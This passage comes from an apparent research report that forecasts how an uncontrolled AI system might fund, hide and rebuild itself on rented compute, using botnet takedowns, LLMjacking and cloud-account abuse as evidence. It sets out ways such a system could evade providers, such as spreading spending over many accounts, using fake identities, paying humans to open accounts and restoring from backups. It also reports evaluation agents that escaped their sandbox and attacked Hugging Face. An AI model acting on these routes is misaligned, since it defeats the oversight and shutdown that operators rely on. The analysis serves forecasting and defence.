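The provider still has to recognise an uncontrolled system among its customers. A system that uses several accounts or stolen login details looks like several unrelated customers. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in only six days after it had ended, even though the agents came from its own evaluation. An agent can also stop using the API. Air and colleagues point out that smaller open-weight models are improving quickly and that a capable system might switch to a cheaper model. To the provider, that switch would look like a customer leaving.

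### How much "no reports" tells a forecaster

Several groups could study Conficker independently, so nobody had to rely on one company's word that the botnet existed or was very large. Porras and colleagues noticed that others were registering the worm's domains to count infections themselves, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, published charts of the infected population. Some groups had better access to the data than others, and the Conficker working group later recommended keeping it at a "trusted neutral sinkhole" with agreed rules for sharing. The groups also disagreed about how to estimate the number of infected computers from the number of IP addresses. A year after the outbreak, estimates for Conficker A and B ranged from five to thirteen million computers, based on about six million addresses.

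Records of an AI system's API requests, or of its hosting accounts and payments, belong to the company that holds them, so outsiders can't repeat the count. Even a company that recognises such a system may have commercial or legal reasons not to publish.

This changes what a forecaster can conclude from silence. Suppose that the forecaster starts with a probability *p* that an uncontrolled AI system exists, and that if it does, there is a probability *r* that somebody will publish a report about it within a year. Ignoring false reports, the probability that the system exists after a year without any report is

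p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

With a starting probability of 10%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a report if the system exists | Probability that it exists after a year of silence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |

These numbers are illustrative. A 95% chance of a report might suit a botnet like Conficker, with millions of hosts contacting servers that anyone could set up. For a system on rented servers, suppose the hosting company has a 40% chance of recognising it and a 50% chance of publishing if it does. The chance of a report is then 20%, so a year without one barely changes the forecast.

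A lack of published reports is better evidence against large systems than against small ones. If each account had an independent 5% chance of leading to a published report, a system with three accounts would have a 14% chance of exposure and one with 60 accounts would have a 95% chance. These chances are not independent, however, because whatever makes one account look ordinary probably makes the others look ordinary too. Even a large system might therefore go unreported for longer than this calculation suggests.

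A company that searches its customer accounts and announces that it found no uncontrolled AI system provides more information than one that says nothing. But the announcement covers only that company's customers, not a system running on hardware that someone owns rather than rents, and its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

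## Rented compute and self-funding: evidence from abused cloud accounts and agents that earn

An AI system needs computing power that somebody has to pay for. A system on rented servers has no reason to contact a sinkhole, so billing records are the most likely place to find it.

An uncontrolled AI system could run in three ways. It could rent GPUs and run an open-weight model on them, as the hypothetical four-server system does. It could use a commercial model through an API, with either its own account or a stolen key, the secret code the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. Or it could run a model on machines it has broken into.

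| Way of running | Who pays | What trace it leaves | Who has the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | The system | Account, payments, hours of GPU use | Hosting company, payment company |
| API with its own account | The system | Account, payments, text of the requests | Model provider |
| API with a stolen key | The key's owner | Unexpected charges, unusual requests | Key's owner, model provider |
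| Hijacked machines | The machines' owner | Unfamiliar software, heavy processor use, higher bills | Owner, and the cloud company if the owner rents |

In the two cases of theft, somebody loses money and has a reason to investigate, but nobody has a reason to complain about a customer who rents GPUs and pays on time. People ran all the operations described below, and all of them involved theft, unpaid bills or abuse of free offers. Such abuse is probably easier to detect than a paying AI system would be.

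### PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts

The group behind PurpleUrchin mined cryptocurrency largely on free trials of cloud services. Mining means doing calculations that a cryptocurrency network rewards with new coins. Each trial provides little computing power, so the group wrote software to open accounts in bulk.

The security firm Sysdig uncovered the operation in October 2022. According to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*, Sysdig found more than 30 accounts on the software platform GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on Buddy. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then analysed more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's software and access logs. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. The total is over 40 times Sysdig's,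 but both counts describe the same group, which Unit 42 calls Automated Libra.

Unit 42 traced the activity of the group behind PurpleUrchin back to August 2019 and estimated, with medium confidence, that its operations began in early 2020. If that is right, PurpleUrchin ran for more than two years before anyone described it publicly.

The 130,000 accounts are a cumulative total. Unit 42 doesn't say how many were active at any one time, but the number was probably much smaller because the group abandoned each account when its free allowance or credit ran out.

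Each account cost its provider very little. Sysdig estimated that a free GitHub account cost GitHub $15 a month, and one of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190. A provider looking at one account would see a small bad debt. The group's own files showed that the accounts were connected, but no provider had those files.

The operation continued after Sysdig publicized it. The group opened GitHub accounts fastest in November 2022, the month after Sysdig's discovery, at three to five a minute. Unit 42 cautions that it had only partial data on these accounts, so the timing of the peak is uncertain.

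### Stolen access to AI models

In May 2024, Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the account owner's expense, a practice it named LLMjacking. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 for a newer, more expensive model. Both figures are calculations of what an attacker could spend, not actual bills.

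Sysdig monitored attackers' requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Attackers made a few hundred requests on most days, but 61,000 of the more than 85,000 detected over several months came within three hours on 11 July 2024. A daily or monthly average would describe this pattern badly, and an investigator who checked on almost any other day would have concluded that the problem was minor.

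Sysdig could also read some of the prompts. About 95% were for role-playing conversations, often adult ones. This sample came from the less careful attackers, though. Others checked whether an account recorded prompts, and if it did, they avoided the account or turned the recording off. Amazon's separate log of the models an account called still worked in those cases, so investigators could see that somebody was using a model but not what for.

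Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant published a report on LLMjacking on 2 November 2026. Attackers ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the attackers' access.

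Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that one group used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Stolen keys also supplied a service that resold supposedly unlimited access to the latest models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legal subscription usually costs $100 to $250. The service left one company with charges of nearly $1 million. It repeatedly went down, which Google attributed to victims discovering the theft and blocking their keys.

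The bill is therefore a useful but late signal. It measures the victim's loss, and someone using a stolen key pays nothing, so they have no financial reason to limit their use. To keep a stolen key for months, an AI system could make far fewer requests than these resellers did. The owner might then take longer to notice, and it would be hard to tell from the eventual bill how long the system had been running.

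Attackers have also run their own AI systems on victims' cloud accounts. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, September 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked espionage group was running AI models inside cloud environments it had broken into, which gave it free computing power and less outside monitoring. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who applied for a larger GPU allowance in a victim's name and then started several large servers at the victim's expense.

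That case is the nearest precedent for an AI system on hijacked machines, and infected hosts are again an awkward unit of measurement. The intruder ordered new GPU servers rather than infecting existing ones, so a count of infected hosts could miss them entirely. The cloud company, however, had a record of the application, the servers and the charges.

### Why mining would not pay the rent

Cryptojacking, which is mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission, is older than LLMjacking and shows how much a victim's bill can differ from the thief's income. It continues in 2026. In July, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers had taken over AI gateways, which are programs that pass a company's requests to AI models. The gateways were connected to Bedrock, a service that sells access to language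 models, but the attackers used them to mine cryptocurrency.

Hindustan Times' *Crypto-miners are quietly colonising computers* reports earnings and losses from earlier cases. A man in Nebraska mined nearly $1 million in coins and left his victims with more than $3.5 million in cloud fees. The US aid agency USAID received a bill of nearly $500,000 after attackers guessed a password. In Ukraine, police arrested a man who had allegedly mined almost $2 million over two years. Sysdig estimated in 2022 that each dollar of mined cryptocurrency cost victims an average of $53.

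The Nebraska man therefore earned about 29 cents for each dollar of computing power he used, and the average miner in Sysdig's estimate earned about two cents. That is profitable for a thief, who pays nothing, but a system that rented the same servers would lose most of what it spent. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 15, so a forecaster can't use victims' bills to estimate what an operation earns.

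### What four servers cost

The hypothetical system's 32 GPUs come to 768 GPU-hours a day. If *p* is the price of one GPU-hour, its rent is

daily cost = 768 × p.

Prices vary a good deal even for one type of chip. The cloud company Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at $4.50 an hour on demand. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives lower figures for mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53 and an index of $2.74 for prices customers paid. The table uses 30-day months.

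| Price per GPU-hour | Four servers, per day | Four servers, per month | A fifth server, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | $2,104 | $63,130 | $15,782 |
| $3.53 | $2,711 | $81,331 | $20,333 |
| $4.50 | $3,456 | $103,680 | $25,920 |

At Nebius's price, the system needs $103,680 a month to keep its four servers and $129,600 to keep five. These sums exclude storage, fees and anything else it might have to buy.

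The system's income is a separate and much less certain assumption. The next table shows how many eight-GPU servers the system could afford if its income stayed the same as it added servers, for example because it had a fixed number of customers.

| Monthly income | At $2.74 | At $3.53 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| $100,000 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| $130,000 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

With an income of $100,000, the same system would grow at the lowest price, stay at four servers at the middle price and shrink at the highest.

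If each new server earns as much as the others, the system only needs to save the first month's rent. If it earns 10% more than its costs at $4.50, it has $10,368 left each month and could start a fifth server after two and a half months.

A price change can also be mistaken for a defender's action. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026. A four-server system with a fixed income of $100,000 a month would have had $11,296 left over in September and been $3,680 short in October. It would then have had to drop a server unless it had savings or found a cheaper provider. An investigator who counted only servers would record a 25% loss in a month when nobody had tried to stop the system.

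Nebius rents H100s more cheaply, from $0.79 an hour, to customers who accept that it can interrupt their use. That price is a minimum and changes with demand, but at that rate four servers would cost about $18,200 a month. Interruptions would be a nuisance for most businesses, but a system with a full copy of its model on each server could lose one server and keep running.

An agent with money may still be unable to rent GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity was sold out in spring 2026 and that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. A one-year contract is cheaper than renting by the hour, but it requires a provider willing to trust the customer for a year.

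The break-even point per unit of text looks low. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running open-weight models on rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, if the GPUs are always busy. Any work that earns more than that per million tokens would cover the rent. But anyone can rent the same GPUs and run the same model, so selling tokens alone is unlikely to leave much profit. The system would need to use its tokens for something that customers value more, and find enough customers to keep 32 GPUs busy.

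### What agents have earned

Two tests published in 2025 gave language models a small business to run. One of them, *Vending-Bench* by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, simulated a vending machine. The model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock from suppliers and set the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Results varied widely. Every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it lost track of its orders, and the models rarely recovered.

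*Vending-Bench* used simulated customers and did not deduct the cost of running the model from the score. Claude's average gain of about $1,700 would have paid for the four hypothetical servers for half a day at $4.50 per GPU-hour.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), also with Andon Labs, moved the test to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold some items below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, some of whom enjoyed testing Claude, so the shop might have done better with less playful customers.

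Both tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But even if the shop had made a small profit, it would still have depended on Anthropic, which supplied the model, the premises and most of the customers.

To tell whether an agent supports itself, an investigator would need to distinguish between the money it earns from unrelated customers and everything its owner or well-wishers provide, including starting money, free computing power and the owner's unpaid work. An agent given $100,000 in cryptocurrency could pay for the four servers for almost 29 days without earning anything. It would pay its own bills in the sense that no person approved each payment, but it would stop when the gift ran out.

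The iLands platform deactivates agents that run out of money, but the survivors haven't necessarily earned what they spend. According to a Dagens PS headline, agents were begging for money, and a donation keeps an agent running as well as a sale does.

None of these cases documents an agent that covered the full cost of its own hosting from independent customers. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, the four-server system would need 1,728 subscribers paying $60 a month, the price of the illegal resale service, to cover its rent. Such an agent might go unnoticed, but that many customers would leave traces with payment companies and might complain when something went wrong.

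### Can companies stop a system by stopping its payments?

In principle, a system that must pay rent every month is easier to stop than a botnet. When a hosting company closes an account, the system loses those servers, and nobody has to clean thousands of infected computers. The outages at the resale service suggest that blocking stolen keys disrupts even people who are good at stealing them. Large customers are also easier to notice, and a hosting company may well look into a new one who spends $100,000 a month.

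The system could respond by spreading its spending over many small accounts, and PurpleUrchin shows that software can open them quickly. If each account could run up a debt of $190 before the provider closed it, that would pay for a little over five hours on one eight-GPU server at $4.50 per GPU-hour. To keep four servers running, the system would need about 18 new accounts a day. PurpleUrchin's software opened that many on GitHub in about six minutes at the low end of its peak rate.

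PurpleUrchin is good evidence that opening accounts is not much of an obstacle, but weak evidence that accounts like these would provide enough GPUs for the four-server system. Its accounts mostly gave it small amounts of ordinary computing power, and a provider is unlikely to let an unknown customer start eight scarce GPUs on credit. The system would also have to move its model to a new server several times a day.

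In Crawley and Tanaka's population model, closing accounts adds to the share of units lost in each period. The basic version keeps this share constant, which they compare to credentials expiring at a steady rate, but they suggest letting it rise with the size of the population if larger groups are easier to detect. Whether it would rise depends on how the system buys computing power. A hosting company can shut down ten servers under one account by investigating one customer and closing that account, but ten servers spread across ten accounts with different companies may be no easier to find than a single server.

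Identity checks and billing limits work against different kinds of abuse. An identity check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key belongs to a real customer who has already passed the check, but a spending limit would catch the theft or at least cap the damage. An AI system that pays for its own compute stays within its spending limit, so only an identity check could expose it.

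There may be several ways around identity checks. Unit 42 had high confidence that PurpleUrchin used fake profiles and card details for some of its accounts, and it found more than 40 cryptocurrency wallets. A system that earned cryptocurrency could look for a provider that accepts it and does little to verify customers. It could also pay people to open accounts or buy hardware for it. If most large providers checked their customers carefully, the system could still turn to the others, although they might charge more or have fewer GPUs.

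The Chinese market for Nvidia chips suggests how much a ban can raise the price of compute. The United States bans direct shipments of the most advanced chips to mainland China, but Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) reports that smugglers still bring them in. A server with eight B300 chips costs around $3 million there, two and a half to four times the US price of $770,000 to $1.2 million, and buyers may have to wait several weeks. A similar mark-up on rent would be a serious problem for a system that only just covers its costs. At two and a half times Nebius's price, renting four servers would cost $259,200 a month.

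Governments have mostly treated customer checks as a national security matter. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. On 16 November 2026, it issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Providers presumably have to learn more about who is behind an account to comply. But the rule as Freedom Bunker describes it targets Chinese firms, so it would not obviously affect an AI system posing as a small company from another country.

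The rule may even have made GPUs easier to get outside China. Freedom Bunker reports that operators in Southeast Asia began offering chips for resale after it came out, and that the rental price of a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 by late November. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but excluding some customers leaves more hardware for the rest.

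Even a strict identity check would confirm only that a real person matches the name on the account. A person hired by an AI system to open the account would pass. The hosting company would then have someone to contact, but that person might not know what was running on the servers or how to stop it.

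## How long infections last after a takedown

Computers in a botnet can stay infected for years after a takedown. The longest record is of the Conficker worm. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the logs of its sinkholes from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected years after the worm's creators had abandoned it.

### Six years of Conficker logs

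The logs contain 223 million different IP addresses for 2009 alone, far more than the number of infected computers. To limit the overcount from changing addresses, Asghari and colleagues counted the addresses that appeared in each hour and averaged the hourly counts. Such counts miss many infected computers, but this doesn't distort a decay rate as long as the share missed stays about the same.

When a sinkhole broke down, infections seemed to vanish and then return. The researchers therefore compared each week's count with the median for the surrounding two months and discarded the 10% of weeks that differed most. They divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. Their analysis covered 62 countries, leaving out India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where something seemed to block the worm's traffic for months at a time.

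In these countries the number of infections grew, levelled off and then slowly fell. Asghari and colleagues described this with two curves that meet at the peak:

before the peak: bots(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

after the peak: bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − tP))

Before the peak, the model uses the logistic curve that other researchers had fitted to Code Red, with growth rate *r*, ceiling *C* and midpoint *t0*. After the peak, at time *tP* and height *H*, the number of infections falls at a constant weekly rate, *γ*. The curves fitted well in every country, with an R² of at least 0.95.

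Peaks in Conficker infections clustered around the last weeks of 2010, nearly two years after defenders began cutting its authors off from the infected computers. Conficker didn't need instructions from them to spread, so it kept growing until it ran short of vulnerable computers. In much of the world, it was no smaller a year after the takedown.

### A half-life of 77 weeks

The median decay rate was 0.009 a week. After a year, the share of infections left is

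e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 0.63,

so the botnet lost about 37% of its hosts. Its half-life, the time it takes to lose half of them, is ln 2 / 0.009, or about 77 weeks.

| Countries | Weekly decay rate | Left after a year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.005 | 77% | 139 weeks |
| Median | 0.009 | 63% | 77 weeks |
| Fast | 0.013 or more | 50% or less | 52 weeks or less |

At the median rate, about 10% of infections would remain five years after the peak. DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still contacting Conficker's command addresses nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

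Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries tried to speed up the cleanup with national centres that collected data on infected computers, passed it to internet providers and helped customers remove malware. Asghari and colleagues found no clear difference in decay rates between countries with and without such centres (p = 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time). Only a handful of the 62 countries had centres, so the test could have missed a modest effect. In the Netherlands, for example, infections fell faster among home internet providers than on other networks.

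People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent Conficker data to the providers, but the providers may not have acted on it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers they had notified ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected computers were less likely than average to upgrade or replace them.

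Defenders can clean up much faster if they can make infected hosts remove the malware themselves. The FBI used a substitute command server to uninstall the Coreflood malware, which stole financial information, from 19,000 computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*, an FBI agent testified that these removals, warnings to victims, and help from internet providers and antivirus companies had together shrunk the Coreflood botnet by more than 95%. Conficker's signature check prevented defenders from removing it the same way.

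### A botnet that hardly shrank

A botnet that spreads by itself may survive even an uninstall command. Mozi infected routers, video recorders and other small devices, which passed the malware directly to one another. In late 2023, somebody sent out an update that removed it, which many people described as a complete takedown. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. The number stayed roughly level, although nobody had released new code or commands.

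Half of the infections appeared to last less than about ten and a half hours in the researchers' monitoring data. The total number of infections held steady because infected devices kept infecting others through flaws that had been public for years. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old devices.

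Half-life can therefore describe either how long a single infection lasts or how quickly the whole botnet shrinks. A typical Mozi infection was gone within a day, but the botnet as a whole showed no clear decay. For Conficker, too, the decay rate combines cleanup with reinfection, so individual computers may have lost the infection faster than the botnet shrank.

### Operators who rebuild

Conficker and Mozi survived because nobody removed the malware or because it kept spreading without instructions. Other botnets recovered because their operators rebuilt them, sometimes with entirely new hosts.

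GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and had between 500,000 and a million infected computers, according to an estimate reported by TechCentral.ie. The Shadowserver Foundation, which helped with the operation, dates the takeover to 30 May 2014. CRN's *DOJ* reports that the number of infected computers fell from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July. That decline was about nine times as fast as Conficker's median rate, but it covers only the first month, when the operation was in the news. *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* (2014) reports that all or nearly all of the active machines now contacted only the court-approved substitute server.

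On 10 July, 41 days after the takeover, a new version arrived in spam emails. Sophos' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* reports that the old network was still in defenders' hands. The new version dropped the peer-to-peer system and calculated domain names from the date. The security firm Arbor Networks saw 429 victims in its sinkhole on 21 July and 8,494 four days later, after a large spam campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *GameOver Zeus Variant Begins Exponential Botnet Build* gives a total of 12,353 addresses over three weeks, at most about 2.5% of the old botnet's estimated size.

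Emotet, which criminals used to deliver other malware, took longer to come back. Police seized its servers in January 2021, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They replaced the malware on the servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the operators. Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) reports that the police file uninstalled Emotet from the infected machines in April 2021.

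Emotet reappeared on 14 November 2021, so its return can hardly have depended on computers still infected from before the takedown. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, reports that the operators set up command servers first and gathered few infected computers until mid-January. By early March, the researchers had counted about 130,000. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who attributed the recovery largely to the operators of the Conti ransomware, who had used Emotet to get into victims' networks.

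A police operation in May 2025 seized about 2,300 domains belonging to Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and files. Its developers rent it to other criminals. The main developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had twice wiped his server's disks, including the backups, but could not confiscate the machine. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that new infrastructure appeared within weeks. The operators also moved many of their domains from the American company Cloudflare to other providers, including some in Russia.

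The other operation disrupted DanaBot, malware that steals banking details. It removed 300 servers and 650 domains, according to ZeroFox, but researchers saw a new version on 10 November. Paganini (2025) reports in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* that the researchers also identified its command servers and the cryptocurrency wallets its operators used.

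| Malware | Cut off | Seen again | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | 30 May 2014 | 10 July 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | 12,353 addresses in three weeks |
| Emotet | January 2021 | 14 November 2021 | 1.6 million computers in nine and a half months | 130,000 computers in about four months |
| Lumma Stealer | May 2025 | Within weeks | Usual number of targeted accounts | Back to usual by July |
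| DanaBot | May 2025 | 10 November 2025 | No count | No count |

The sizes before and after each takedown are only roughly comparable. Emotet's earlier total comes from seized servers and covers more than twice as many months as the later one, which Black Lotus Labs based on traffic across Lumen's network. The Lumma figures count accounts that criminals targeted among Trend Micro's customers, not successful infections.

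### What happens when a company closes an AI system's account

If a hosting company closed the account that holds two of the hypothetical system's four servers, two active units would stop that day. At the median rate, Conficker took about a year and a half to lose half of its hosts. If the other hosting companies also closed their accounts, no forgotten machines would be left running.

The two remaining units could try to replace the lost ones, and how quickly they did so would depend largely on money. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, the first month's rent for one server is $25,920. If each server earns 10% more than its rent and the system has no savings, two servers need five months to pay for a third, and the three need another three and a third months to pay for a fourth. A system with $51,840 in a cryptocurrency wallet could rent both replacements the same afternoon, if a company had GPUs available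 and accepted the payment.

The system would also need its passwords, customer records, and notes on what it was doing. If these existed only on the closed servers, the remaining units might have to find new customers before they could earn anything. Backups elsewhere would solve this problem. If every unit stopped at once, the backups could stay in storage for years, but the system would return only if a person or another running program started it.

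The AI system might also need a new plan. If the company closed the account because of a suspicious pattern of payments, a system that paid for the replacements in the same way could soon lose them too. Lumma's operators responded to their losses by changing providers. An AI system might do something similar, but the botnet cases are weak evidence that it could, because people did the rebuilding in all of them. In the closest laboratory example, the agent that the Toronto researchers missed when they stopped the others still had the administrator passwords, so it needed little new planning to recover.

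An AI worm on hijacked devices would probably leave a long tail of infections like Conficker's. As with Conficker, some owners would ignore warnings or not know that their device was infected, and copies of the worm could reinfect devices after a cleanup. Many of the remaining devices might do little, since those without a GPU would need a model running elsewhere. If defenders cleaned every machine that ran a model, the other devices might still contain the agent's software, but there would be no active units.

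### Why counting the remaining hosts misleads

A count of remaining hosts can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Nearly a million computers had Conficker in 2014, but nobody was using them as a botnet, though they were still a problem for their owners. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's, although the overlap fell to 6% when they compared the logs day by day. The count helped find vulnerable computers, but it couldn't be used to judge whether Conficker's creators could regain control of them.

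The opposite error, treating a low or falling infection count as a sign that the threat is ending, is more serious for a forecaster. Emotet had hardly any infected computers on the day its command servers reappeared. In July 2014, the old GameOver Zeus network was losing hosts while its successor grew. The successor's hosts looked for different domain names, so a forecaster who followed only the defenders' records of the old network would have missed them and seen steady progress.

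A takedown could leave an AI system on rented servers with as few as one running unit. A drop from four units to one is a 75% reduction, but the system could be back to four within a day if the last unit has the money, the saved state and a provider willing to rent to it. Another system might keep all four units but lose its only source of income, and it would stop when the next rent was due.

### What to measure instead of decay

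Three measurements would be more useful than a decay curve for a system that can rebuild: the time until it becomes active again, the share of its functions it restores, and the number of cut-offs it survives. A cut-off is any action that deprives the system of something it needs, such as servers, money or access to a model.

The time to renewed activity depends on what counts as activity. Emotet's command servers returned after about nine and a half months, but infected computers took almost a year to return in large numbers. For an AI system, renewed activity could begin when the system resumes work towards its goal, or not until it adds a new unit. Either way, investigators would measure the time until somebody noticed the activity, so the true recovery could be faster.

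A long silence also doesn't prove that a system has gone for good. Emotet came back more than six months after its takedown, and DanaBot more than five months after its own. Any recovery time should therefore be reported with the length of the observation period, and a system that wasn't seen for six months should be described as "not seen again within six months" rather than "did not survive".

For a quick recovery to show resilience, the takedown must also have caused a real interruption. Trend Micro saw only a slight dip in the number of accounts that Lumma targeted in May 2025. Many of the criminals who rented Lumma may have been able to keep operating, so its quick return to normal is weaker evidence of resilience than a recovery from a complete stop would be.

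**Share of functions restored.** Investigators could list what a system did before the cut-off and check which of those things it can do again. Before 2021, Emotet turned some infected computers into relays that hid its main servers. The relays made up as much as 80% of the command servers that Lumen's Black Lotus Labs reported at the time, but the researchers had seen none by March 2022. They could not tell whether the operators had abandoned the relays or had not yet rebuilt them.

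The list should describe what the system achieves, not how. The new GameOver Zeus had no peer-to-peer network, but its operators had found another way to send instructions to infected computers. For the four-server system, the list might include running a model, earning money, paying for servers, adding units and working towards its goal. After losing two servers, it could still do all of these at half capacity. After a payment company froze its money, it could run its models at full capacity for a while but could not pay for servers or add units. A single percentage would hide this difference, so it would be better to publish the list along with the remaining capacity.

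The number of **separate cut-offs survived** matters because surviving once may be luck. A system with an independent 50% chance of surviving each cut-off will survive three in a row one time in eight. Lumma's activity fell again in the autumn of 2025, after somebody published the identities of its alleged core members and many customers moved to rival products. Trend Micro detected renewed activity from the week of 20 October. Lumma had therefore recovered from both a technical attack and the exposure of its alleged core members, which is stronger evidence of resilience than recovering twice from the loss of a few domains.

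Two actions against a system should count as separate cut-offs only if the system resumed its activity in between. Without this rule, closing three accounts on the same morning would count as three cut-offs. A report should also give the number of attempts, for example "survived two of two", and list what each one took away.

### A returning system or a new copy?

Other criminals who have the same malware can start their own botnets, as Softpedia's *Almost 10,000 bots attempt to contact security firm sinkhole* points out, so similar code alone does not show that the original operators have returned. GameOver Zeus was based on an older program, Zeus, whose source code had leaked in 2011. The GameOver Zeus operators signed their most important commands with a secret key, so a new botnet that used the same key would have been much better evidence that they were back.

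The problem is worse with an open-weight model, because everyone who downloads it gets identical files. If a similar AI system appeared a month after defenders had closed all the four-server system's accounts, investigators would have to rely on evidence other than the model files.

| What investigators find | Why it suggests a return | Why it may not be one |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and agent software | A surviving copy would probably use them | Other people may have downloaded them |
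| The same private notes and customer records | Outsiders would not normally have them | Someone may have copied a backup |
| Payments from the same cryptocurrency wallet | Spending the money requires a secret key | Someone may have stolen the key |
| An order for the new server from one of the old ones | It links the two systems directly | A person may have been logged in to the old server |

Private notes and wallet keys can show that the new system continues the work of the old one, but not who started it. To find that out, investigators would need the hosting companies' records of logins, orders and payments from around the time the new server started. If an old server ordered the new one shortly before its own account closed, with no sign of a person logged in, that would be strong evidence that the system had replaced itself. If every known unit had been off for a month by then, either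 an undiscovered unit existed or somebody had restarted the system.

Someone might find a backup of the system and restore it out of curiosity. The restored system would have the old one's notes, money and customers, and might resume its work. It would still not have survived the cut-off, because it needed a human to restart it. Whether it was uncontrolled again would depend on whether that person could also switch it off.

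## What investigators could count in the AI incidents of 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 each had a task from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. Many found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used weaknesses in the same service to reach the internet.

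Hugging Face published its timeline of the attack in July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. It is from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and it analyses the agents' messages and transcripts. Together, the three accounts give several different figures for the attack's size.

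| Unit | Number | Whose records |
|---|---|---|
| Agents launched for the tests | Tens of thousands | OpenAI |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | OpenAI |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | OpenAI |
| Messages and files on the board | Over 70,000 | OpenAI |
| Attacker actions | About 17,600 | Logs from a code sandbox, recovered by Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face workers that ran the agents' commands | 41 | OpenAI |

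Even the number of messages depends on what counts as one. OpenAI's copy of the storage area that served as the main board held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had the prefix that agents used for messages, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to post them. Wijk and colleagues sorted the fragments and arrived at about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. A question about whether the agents had exchanged a million messages would therefore resolve yes if every entry with the prefix counted as a message, but no under Wijk and colleagues' count.

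Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes a single attacker, "an autonomous AI agent", and covers the actions from 9 to 13 July that the company could recover. The number of actions gives little idea of how many agents took part, since 17,600 actions could come from one agent or from 700 agents taking about 25 each.

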